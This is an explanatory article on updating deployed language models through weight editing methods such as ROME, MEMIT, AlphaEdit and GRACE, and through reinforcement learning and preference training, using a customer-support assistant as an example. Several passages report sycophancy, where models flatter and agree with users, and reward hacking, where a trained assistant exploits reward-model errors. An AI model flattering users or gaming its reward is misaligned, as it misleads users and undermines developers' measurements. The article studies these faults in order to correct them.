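# Model Editing and Reinforcement Learning for Updating the Behaviour of Deployed Language Models

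## Why deployed models are revised, and the two ways to do it

Updating a deployed language model means changing how it answers after people have begun to use it. A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights, which are billions of numbers, determine how probable each possible next token is. Developers set the weights in training, first on a huge body of text and then on examples and judgements of good answers. After release, the weights stay the same until developers change them, which they do often, sometimes within weeks and under the same product name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT moved to a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 while OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, still ran the July version.

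The two main ways to revise a deployed model are model editing and reinforcement learning. Model editing alters a small part of the weights, or the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), to change its behaviour on chosen inputs. Reinforcement learning trains the model further on a reward, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### What prompts a revision

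Some faults only show up in use. The best-known is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a Wall Street Journal report that links OpenAI's GPT-4o to several cases of serious harm after lengthy conversations, with the caution that the link does not establish a cause. OpenAI later retired the model and said that its successor, GPT-5, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, attribute such faults to imperfect rewards and changing user needs. Their other example is overthinking, where a reasoning model wastes computation on needlessly long reasoning.

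A developer's policy for its models can also change. In October 2026 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that the new text has five central values and drops most of the detailed style rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so a rewritten policy need not require a very different model. Still, a model that learned the old style rules in training will keep following them until someone retrains it or instructs it otherwise.

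Companies also revise deployed models when users' tastes change, or when they come to understand those tastes better. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes one ChatGPT model that OpenAI meant to feel less "cringe" and another, about two months later, that it meant to be more concise.

An update that improves one behaviour can coincide with a decline in others. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. These figures compare two whole versions, so they don't prove that the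 change of tone caused the errors.

### A target that moves

Suppose a software company runs a support assistant on a language model. The company gives refunds for 30 days. A customer writes that the refund period is 90 days and asks how to claim a refund, and the assistant agrees and lists the steps. Staff find that it also agrees with other false claims, such as that the free plan includes phone support. They want it to stop endorsing false claims but keep all the behaviour they had already approved: confirming true claims, staying polite with angry customers and refusing to give out other people's account details.

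Ordinary alignment, the training that brings a model's behaviour into line with people's preferences, assumes a single pass over a fixed set of judgements. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, argue that this no longer fits models in long use, because regulations, cultural norms and newly discovered failures keep changing what counts as a good answer. Their survey covers continual learning, in which a model learns a series of things without losing the earlier ones. Continual alignment is the version of that problem for behaviour: developers repeatedly revise a deployed model so that it fits current preferences or policy while earlier approved behaviour survives. The survey puts this in one formula, given here in simpler notation:

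$$L(\theta) = P_t(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{old}}) - \gamma\, M_{\text{old}}$$

The left-hand side is a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. The symbol θ stands for the weights and *t* for the current round of revision. The policy, π<sub>θ</sub>, is the model treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

- P<sub>t</sub>(θ) is the current preference loss. It is high when the assistant still endorses false claims.
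- R(π<sub>θ</sub>, π<sub>old</sub>) is the retention term, which anchors the new policy to the earlier approved policies, π<sub>old</sub>. The number λ sets how much a departure from them costs.
- M<sub>old</sub> is an optional memory of past preferences, with its own weight γ. It carries a minus sign because good use of the memory lowers the loss.

When λ is zero, only the latest complaint counts, and when λ is very large, the assistant hardly changes. Methods fill in the formula's terms differently. *LifeAlign* (2025), for instance, proposes a memory-based method for learning new preferences while keeping older alignment.

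Training a model on something new can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour. *Thomson* (2026) reports an experiment that shifted models towards a new stance on contested geopolitical topics, as judged by a panel of five language models. Every comparison method also made the models refuse fewer unsafe requests. The paper's own method, Snowdon, shifted the models further and lowered their refusal rate by only 0.8 percentage points. That result comes from Snowdon's developers, but the failure of the other methods matters more to the support company, because it shows that a model can adopt a new behaviour and lose a safeguard that nobody meant to change.

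Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting from conflict, and say that most current methods deal only with forgetting. If the company once trained its assistant never to contradict a customer, for example, that norm is incompatible with the new one. A retention term only penalises departures from the old policy and can't determine which norm should take priority, so somebody has to decide which parts of the old behaviour to preserve.

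### Model editing and its four tests

Most research on editing concerns facts. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) defines an edit by an input, the output the model is currently most likely to give, and the output that should become most likely instead. For the support assistant, the input might be "Refunds are open for 90 days, right?", the current output "Yes", and the replacement "No, refunds close after 30 days".

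Some methods calculate a correction to a weight matrix directly, and others run ordinary training steps but change only a few weights. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the training approach and adjusts one matrix in one layer.

Researchers then apply four tests. Success on the target, which papers usually call reliability, is the share of edited prompts that now get the new answer. Generalisation is the degree to which the edit also takes effect on rephrasings and related cases. Locality is the degree to which behaviour on unrelated inputs stays unchanged. General ability, which *SCAN* (2026) treats as a separate test, covers reasoning and knowledge across many subjects. A typical factual case, from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), is an edit that makes Claudia Sheinbaum the answer to a question about Mexico's president. The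 new answer should also appear when the question comes in other words. For the support assistant the tests might look like this:

| Test | Prompt after the edit | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the target | "Refunds are open for 90 days, right?" | No, 30 days |
| Generalisation | "I have three months to get my money back, don't I?" | No, 30 days |
| Locality | "Invoices go out on the first of the month, right?" (true) | Yes, as before |
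| General ability | School mathematics, general knowledge, translation | Same scores as before |

Related cases can require inference as well as recognising a paraphrase. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, test whether a model given new figures for a firm's assets and liabilities can combine the two edits to work out the new debt ratio. The support assistant should likewise be able to tell a customer who bought the product five weeks ago that the refund period is over.

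Tang and colleagues also note that locality compares the new answer with the old one, whether or not the old one was correct. If the support company's testers count the false claim about phone support on the free plan as unrelated to the refund edit, the assistant passes the locality test by continuing to endorse the claim. If they count it as related, the assistant passes by correcting the customer. The boundary between related and unrelated cases is fairly clear for a single fact, but for a habit such as agreeing with people, the developers have to draw it themselves before they can interpret the test scores.

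A high score on the target is little evidence of good scores on the other measures. Jeong and colleagues applied 3,000 edits from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts, to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. One existing method, LocFT-BF, reached 99.77% success on the target but only 1.87% locality, and the model's general-ability score fell from 62.11 to 41.92. Their own method reached 99.70% success, 44.75% locality and a general-ability score of 60.77, but generalised less well (47.37% against 55.83%). The support company would need far fewer than 3,000 edits at once, but small repairs add up in sequential editing, where developers apply each edit to the already edited model without restoring the original weights.

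This happens partly because probabilities sum to one, so when training raises the probability of the new answer, it can also rearrange the probabilities of all the other tokens. Jeong and colleagues stop raising the new answer's probability once it is high enough, and they penalise the rearrangement with a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. This penalty serves the same purpose as the survey's retention term, and reinforcement learning also uses KL divergence.

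### Reinforcement learning from a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method, known as RLHF, in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Next, they collect people's judgements of answers and use them to train a separate reward model that scores answers. Then the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A deployed model has already been through the first step, so a revision begins with new judgements or a corrected reward.

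For the support assistant, the company would gather prompts containing true or false claims and have the assistant write several answers to each. Answers score high if they politely correct a false claim or plainly confirm a true one. Training then adjusts the weights slightly, the new version writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Answers written by the current version of the model are called on-policy data.

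The aim is to maximise expected reward minus a weighted KL divergence:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \Big( \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the collection, *y* is an answer that the current policy generates, *r* is its score, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and answers. The reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, is a frozen model that the policy is kept close to; for a revision, the deployed version is a natural choice. D<sub>KL</sub> is the policy's KL divergence from the reference, and β is its weight. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over the policy's own answers.

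*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without that penalty, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises in a way its designers did not intend. For example, if most of the good answers in the training data for the support company's reward model begin with a correction, the assistant can score well by correcting every customer, including those who are right.

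Zhu and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the old assistant endorses the 90-day claim nine times in ten and corrects it once in ten, and a correction scores 1 while an endorsement scores 0. The best policy then corrects the customer 23% of the time with β at 1 and 94% of the time with β at 0.2. If the old assistant made the correction only once in a thousand answers, the best policy would make it just 13% of the time with β at 0.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever the reward.

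That is one reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers. Staff could write a few hundred good corrections, and training would raise the probability of each token in them. SFT is simpler and cheaper than RLHF, and it can introduce an answer the model would almost never produce by itself. Lambert contrasts SFT, which works token by token towards one particular text, with RLHF, which works on whole responses and also gives negative feedback about what to avoid. He also discusses evidence that on-policy training causes less forgetting.

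Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the other usual comparison. It trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. It needs no separate reward model because the exact solution above can be rearranged to express an answer's reward in terms of the best policy. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the best policy and its probability under the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The standard assumption, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also adopts, is that the difference in reward determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other. DPO can therefore adjust the policy until its probabilities fit the recorded preferences.

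Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) hypothesises that, as the model changes, it may start making mistakes that don't appear in those pairs and that training therefore doesn't penalise. For example, an assistant might stop saying "you're right" but start inventing exceptions to the refund rule. Reinforcement learning would generate and score such answers, so it could penalise them if the reward model recognised them as bad.

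### What each route needs

An edit needs little data, perhaps one prompt with its new answer, plus a set of unrelated prompts to check locality. Reinforcement learning needs a broad collection of prompts and a reliable reward, which is hard to get for sycophancy. Tom's Guide describes a Stanford study in which 11 models sided with people over personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did, and the 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers. If the support company trained its reward model on customers' ratings alone, it might well reinforce the sycophancy it wanted to remove.

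Reinforcement learning can require far more computing than model editing. Zhu and colleagues cite at least 70,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to replicate the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with a model of only 1.5 billion weights. Reasoning models write very long answers, so training a support assistant that gives short replies should take far less computing, but it would still involve generating and scoring answers throughout. Changing one matrix avoids most of that work. Both methods require access to the model's weights or internal activations, which a company usually lacks if it only sends text to another firm's model.

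Testing is harder to cut back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists checks for an October update, including tests of health advice, factual errors, answers to under-18s, attempts to break the safety rules and cases that users had flagged. The locality scores after factual editing suggest that an edit should be tested about as broadly, even if it changed only one matrix. After an edit, the support company should check whether the assistant corrects the refund claim but still endorses the one about phone support, which would mean the edit was too narrow. It should also check whether the assistant disputes true claims, which would mean the edit was too broad. After reinforcement learning, it should check again for disputes of true claims, and for requests the assistant used to refuse but now answers.

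A quicker option is for the company to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to state the refund rule and tell the assistant to check claims before agreeing. This takes minutes and doesn't change the weights, though the assistant may not follow the instruction every time. ChatGPT users can do something similar with custom instructions. A developer can also roll back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. Rollback only helps if the earlier version lacked the fault, and the support assistant may have been agreeing with its customers since launch.

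## How a weight edit changes one stored association

Many methods for editing facts in a language model build on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed it partly to find out where a model stores facts. If they could rewrite a fact by changing one matrix, that would be evidence that the matrix helped to store it. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and an edit might change that to "Paris".

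ROME represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For the support assistant, these could be "the refund period", "lasts" and "30 days". This edit would address only part of the staff's original complaint, because it changes the model's stored association about refunds but not its tendency to agree with customers.

### The layer as a memory

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward part turns the token's vector into an intermediate vector, *k*, then multiplies *k* by a matrix, *W*. The model adds the result, *v* = *Wk*, to the token's vector.

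Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a memory. The vector *k* is a key that encodes the subject, and *v* is a value that encodes what the model retrieves about it. A single matrix can hold many such pairs approximately. With the old keys as the columns of a matrix *K* and their values as the columns of *V*, they assume that training has chosen *W* to minimise the total squared error, ‖*WK* − *V*‖². This is an idealisation, because nobody can list the pairs in a real model, but it turns editing into a problem with an exact solution.

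### Locating the layer

To choose a layer, the researchers used a procedure they call causal tracing. They ran the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, they recorded every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject ("The Space Needle"), so that the model usually lost the right answer.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put one clean vector back, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned.

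They averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The right answer had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points. They then restored only the feed-forward outputs at that token, in runs of ten neighbouring layers, and recovered up to 6.6 points. The same test on attention outputs recovered 1.6 points. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its last token, and made their edits in layer 18.

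Researchers disagree about whether tracing is a good guide to where to edit. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens, it worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, as the tracing had suggested. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between localization and editing in its subtitle. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2023) cite that paper as evidence that methods for picking which weights to update are unreliable. It seems safer to use a trace to shortlist places to edit and then test edits at several layers.

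### Finding the key and the new value

To find the key to edit, *k*\*, ROME runs the model on the subject's name and takes the intermediate vector at the name's last token. That vector varies with the preceding text, so ROME averages it over 20 short random openings. The averaging helps a little, as the overall editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1 without any openings.

The new value, *v*\*, takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which vector means "is in Paris". ROME searches for it by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also drives ordinary training. The search leaves the weights alone. It places a trial vector *z* where the layer's output would be and adjusts *z* to minimise

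$$L(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P_z(o^*\mid x_j + p)\;+\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big)$$

Here *P* gives the unedited model's probabilities, and *P<sub>z</sub>* gives them with *z* in place. *o*\* is the new object ("Paris"), *p* is the prompt for the fact, and *x<sub>j</sub>* is one of *N* random openings. The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more probable.

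The second term uses a different prompt, *p*′, of the form "The Space Needle is a". It penalises changes in the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. The researchers call such a change essence drift. They found it when they used a constrained form of fine-tuning to change the model's stored location for Liberty Island to Scotland, and the resulting model described the island as a university campus. After a ROME edit with the same aim, GPT-2 XL placed the island near Loch Lomond, a detail that nobody had supplied. This suggests that the edit affected related text, but it also shows that an edited model can invent details to fit its new fact.

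### The update

With *k*\* and *v*\* in hand, ROME calculates the new matrix, *W*′, directly:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

- *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the full change: the difference between the value the edit should produce and the one the layer produces now.
- *C* = *KK*<sup>⊤</sup> summarises the old keys, by recording which directions they tend to point in and how strongly. ROME estimates it once, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 keys that the model computes on Wikipedia text.
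- *C*<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of *C*. It turns the update away from the directions that old keys use most.
- The symbol ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row, so (*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*\*)<sup>⊤</sup>*k*\* is a single number.
- Λ is a column vector, equal to the full change divided by that number.

The formula comes from minimising ‖*W*′*K* − *V*‖² subject to *W*′*k*\* = *v*\*. Using a Lagrangian with multiplier Λ gives a condition on *W*′. Subtracting the matching condition for the old *W* leaves (*W*′ − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*\*<sup>⊤</sup>. Multiplying on the right by *C*<sup>−1</sup> gives the update, and substituting this into the constraint gives Λ.

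A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, which explains the method's name. It also means that the edit moves every key's output along the same line. For any key *k*,

$$W'k - Wk = s(k)\,(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

The number *s*(*k*) is the share of the full change that reaches *k*. It equals 1 for the edited key.

### An example in two dimensions

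Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged. Let *k*\* = (1, 0) and *v*\* = (0, 1). The layer currently maps (1, 0) to itself, so the full change is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1), and the new matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

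This maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. A key at (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, so its share is zero and its output stays at (0, 1). A related key at (0.6, 0.8) has a share of 0.6, so its output moves by 0.6 of the full change, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), even though the edit was not meant to affect it.

This overlap lets an edit generalise, but it also causes side effects. "The Space Needle" produces a slightly different key in each sentence, and the edit works in those sentences because their keys lie close to *k*\*. The formula also applies the same change to a different subject whose key lies just as close.

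The matrix *C* gives some protection to keys that are common in the sample of old keys. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) appeared so often that *C* became the identity plus nine times the product of that key with its own transpose. The share of the full change at (0.6, 0.8) would fall from 0.6 to about 0.09. But the output for the key (0, 1), which the edit previously left unchanged, would now move by about 0.64 of the full change in the opposite direction.

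Tests on GPT-2 XL are consistent with this account. On zsRE, a collection of factual questions, Meng and colleagues checked each edit against a randomly drawn unrelated fact, and accuracy was 24.2% both before and after. CounterFact's locality prompts are harder because they concern other subjects for which the old answer is true and should remain so. After an edit to the Eiffel Tower's city, for example, a prompt might ask about the Louvre. The researchers chose such subjects because their internal vectors lie close to the edited one. After ROME's edits, the true answer remained more probable than the inserted one in 75.4% of these cases, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%. Constrained fine-tuning kept it at 70.3% but took effect on only 48.7% of rephrasings, compared with 96.4% for ROME.

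ROME edits also work in only one direction. After an edit changes a model's answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", the model needs a second edit to answer correctly when the question starts from the landmark.

### MEMIT: many edits over several layers

ROME inserts one association at a time. A company that changes its whole price list would want to insert hundreds together, and Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built MEMIT for that purpose. It stacks the new keys into a matrix *K*<sub>1</sub> and their missing changes into a matrix *R*, then adds this to the weights:

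$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

*C*<sub>0</sub> takes the place of *C*, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much the old associations count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT minimises the combined error on old and new associations. In the two-dimensional example with *C*<sub>0</sub> as the identity, MEMIT's formula would move the edited key only halfway to its target, to (0.5, 0.5), and the related key would move by 0.3 of the full change. Raising λ preserves more of the model's old behaviour but weakens the edits. The developers set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights.

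MEMIT also divides the work between layers. Tracing on GPT-J pointed to layers 3 to 8, and the method proceeds as follows:

1. For each fact, it searches for the vector that layer 8 should output at the subject's last token. The search resembles ROME's search for *v*\*.
2. It edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target.
3. It runs the model again, because the change in layer 3 alters the keys that reach later layers.
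4. It edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, layer 5 a quarter, and so on. Layer 8 aims to supply whatever remains.

Each matrix therefore changes less than it would if it carried the whole edit. In the developers' tests, using more layers improved success on the target, generalisation and locality. Edits to late layers, where tracing had found little effect, did considerably worse, which is some evidence for tracing.

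For small numbers of edits, ROME generalised somewhat better than MEMIT, probably because it enforces an exact match. At 10,000 edits, however, MEMIT had a 98.9% success rate on CounterFact, compared with 50.2% for ROME. In a more realistic demonstration, the developers inserted the November 2022 US election results into GPT-J. All the edits succeeded, and 94% also worked on rephrased prompts.

### AlphaEdit: protecting chosen keys

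In both methods, protecting old associations trades off against inserting new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes this trade-off by restricting the directions on which the update can act. If an update multiplied by a protected key gives zero, the layer's output for that key can't change. The directions for which this holds form the null space of the protected keys. In the two-dimensional example, these are the directions at right angles to the protected keys.

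To protect the related key, (0.6, 0.8), the method needs a projection matrix *P* that removes the part of any vector lying along that key:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

In simplified form, the edit now uses *Pk*\* = (0.64, −0.48) where ROME used *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*\*. To reach the same target, it divides by 0.64, which gives the row (1, −0.75):

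$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | After the plain edit | After the projected edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), related | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), at right angles | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

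The shift at the related key is now zero, but the update is larger, because only the part of *k*\* at right angles to the protected key can carry the edit. That part has length 0.8, so the matrix must change by 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much as it would without protection. If the closer key (0.96, 0.28) were protected instead, the matrix would have to change by about 3.6 times as much. With the original protected key, the update also causes a shift at the unprotected key (0, 1), equal to 0.75 of the full change and in the opposite direction. Protecting that key as well would make the edit impossible, because the two protected keys span the whole plane.

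Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so there is much more room. Fang and colleagues estimate the protected keys from about 100,000 Wikipedia facts and find the directions that those keys hardly use. They count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly the keys occupy it, is below 0.01, since exact zeros are rare in practice. The full formula also differs from the simplified one:

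$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

*K<sub>p</sub>* holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method tries to preserve, and *I* is the identity matrix. It comes from a penalty on the size of the update, so the edit no longer has to reach its target exactly. With the numbers above, the edit would move only 39% of the way to its target.

Fang and colleagues prove that the projection leaves the output for preserved knowledge unchanged, but the proof covers only the sampled keys and assumes exact zeros. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, AlphaEdit's locality score was 67.88%, compared with 51.56% for MEMIT and 89.48% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit probably scored below the unedited model because many of the neighbouring subjects, like the key at (0, 1) in the example, were not on the protected list. For the support company,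 protection would depend on whether the sample included keys from its own approved answers, which a sample of Wikipedia facts would mostly lack.

AlphaEdit remains in use, for example as the editor in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026). How it handles earlier edits matters because small shifts accumulate. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that most methods preserved the general ability of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 for fewer than 20 edits.

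### GRACE: a codebook beside the weights

GRACE, a method by Hartvigsen and colleagues, avoids the problem of overlapping keys by leaving the weights unchanged. It attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that entered the layer when the model made a mistake, and the value replaces the layer's output.

For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest stored key. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer computes its output as usual. In a model that generates text, GRACE compares and replaces at the last token of the prompt. So the support company could store "Refunds are open for 90 days, right?" with its corrected answer, without turning the correction into a subject, a relation and an object. GRACE would learn the value through 100 steps of gradient descent, with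 the rest of the model frozen.

A GRACE edit applies in full to keys within its radius and not at all to keys outside it, whereas a weight edit fades with distance. Suppose the codebook holds one key at (1, 0). The related key at (0.6, 0.8) is 0.89 away, and the key at (0, 1) is 1.41 away. With a radius of 0.5, the edit affects neither, so if (0.6, 0.8) is a rephrasing of the refund question, the assistant still gives the wrong answer. With a radius of 1, the related key receives the whole replacement, where ROME would have given it 0.6 of the change. That helps with a rephrasing, but the key could also be a question about invoices, which the edit should leave alone. With a radius of 1.5, the edit also applies to (0, 1).

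GRACE adjusts the radii as new corrections arrive. If a correction lies far from every stored key, GRACE adds it as a new entry with the default radius. If it lies near a key with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius instead of adding an entry. If the nearby key has a different answer, GRACE adds the new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. A conflicting correction at (0.6, 0.8) would therefore leave each key with a radius of 0.45.

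The developers tested the trade-off by making 3,000 edits to T5, a small question-answering model, with default radii of 0.1 and 3.0. The larger radius needed far fewer keys and generalised better to unseen rephrasings, but performance on T5's original, unrelated questions was somewhat worse. Results also depended on which layer was edited. Two of the inner blocks did well on all these measures at both radii, while edits in a late block failed to generalise when the radius was small. GRACE depends on the model placing questions with the same meaning near each other, and some layers do this better than others.

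Developers can inspect a codebook and delete an entry to undo an edit. Its weakness is that an edit does not update other answers that should follow from it. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID leaves its answer about the second-to-last pandemic unchanged.

### What one edit costs

| Method | Reported editing time | Extra storage | Data |
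|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | About 2 s on GPT-2 XL, 4 s on GPT-J | None in the finished model | One fact, plus 100,000 sampled keys once |
| MEMIT | 7.44 hours for 10,000 edits on GPT-J, or 2.7 s each | None in the finished model | A list of facts, plus 100,000 sampled keys once |
| AlphaEdit | "Negligible" addition to existing methods | None in the finished model | A list of facts, plus keys from about 100,000 others once |
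| GRACE | 0.13 s on GPT-2 XL | One key, one value and one radius per entry | One input and its corrected answer |

These times come from different machines and aren't strictly comparable. Hartvigsen and colleagues timed ROME at 0.64 seconds on GPT-2 XL, about a third of its developers' own figure, so GRACE was roughly five times as fast in a like-for-like test. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports about 9 hours for 10,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-J, and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model run at lower numerical precision.

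Searching for target vectors took 6.54 of MEMIT's 7.44 hours. The developers ran the searches one after another but note that they could run in parallel. Even so, speed isn't the main attraction of these methods. Fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J on the same 10,000 facts took 29 minutes, but it left the model unable to write normal text. MEND, which uses a second network to predict weight changes, took 98 seconds but needs hours or days of training beforehand.

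Meng and colleagues ran their MEMIT experiments on GPT-J with a single graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, and needed at least two processors for a model of 20 billion weights. GRACE's entries take up very little memory by comparison. After 1,000 edits to T5, the codebook had 137 entries and held 210,569 numbers, or 0.35% of the model's size. The codebook stays this small only if many edits share the same short answer. When the GRACE team corrected 1,392 sentences in biographies written by a language model, each correction was a different sentence, and the codebook grew to 1,341 entries. A support assistant's corrections would probably fall between these two cases.

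GRACE also slows the model down, because the model must search the codebook on every input. On T5, answers were 1.32 times slower to compute on average, and the slowdown did not grow as the codebook expanded to about 4,500 entries. It might be smaller in a large model, where the search is a smaller share of the computation. For a single refund correction, ROME takes only a few seconds, whereas GRACE would slow the answer to every customer's question.

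## What factual edits do to the rest of the model

A support assistant may need a new correction every week, so the company has to know what happens as edits accumulate. Li and colleagues tested this in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024). They applied CounterFact edits one at a time and ran general tests at intervals. Their seven methods included ROME, MEMIT, MEND, GRACE, PMET (a close relative of MEMIT) and KN (which alters individual neurons). The models included 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights.

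The general tests covered knowledge, arithmetic, common sense and reading comprehension. The best known of them, MMLU, asks multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

### How many edits a model can take

The table gives MMLU scores in per cent. Before any edits, Llama 2 scored 45.9 and Mistral 62.3.

| Model and method | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
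| Llama 2, ROME | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | – |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 |
| Llama 2, PMET | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama 2, MEND | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| Mistral, ROME | 61.5 | 38.6 | 0 | – |
| Mistral, MEMIT | 62.5 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 0 |
| Mistral, PMET | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a score of zero means the model has stopped giving usable answers. Li and colleagues asked the same arithmetic question at different stages of editing. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second and 30% fewer than that in its third, which makes 366 in total. Unedited Llama 2 got this right. After 50 edits, the ROME version answered 9 and the MEMIT version 306, both in readable English. After 100 ROME edits, the model no longer produced a sensible reply. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the model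 responded to any prompt with an empty string or random characters. The researchers call this the "muting effect".

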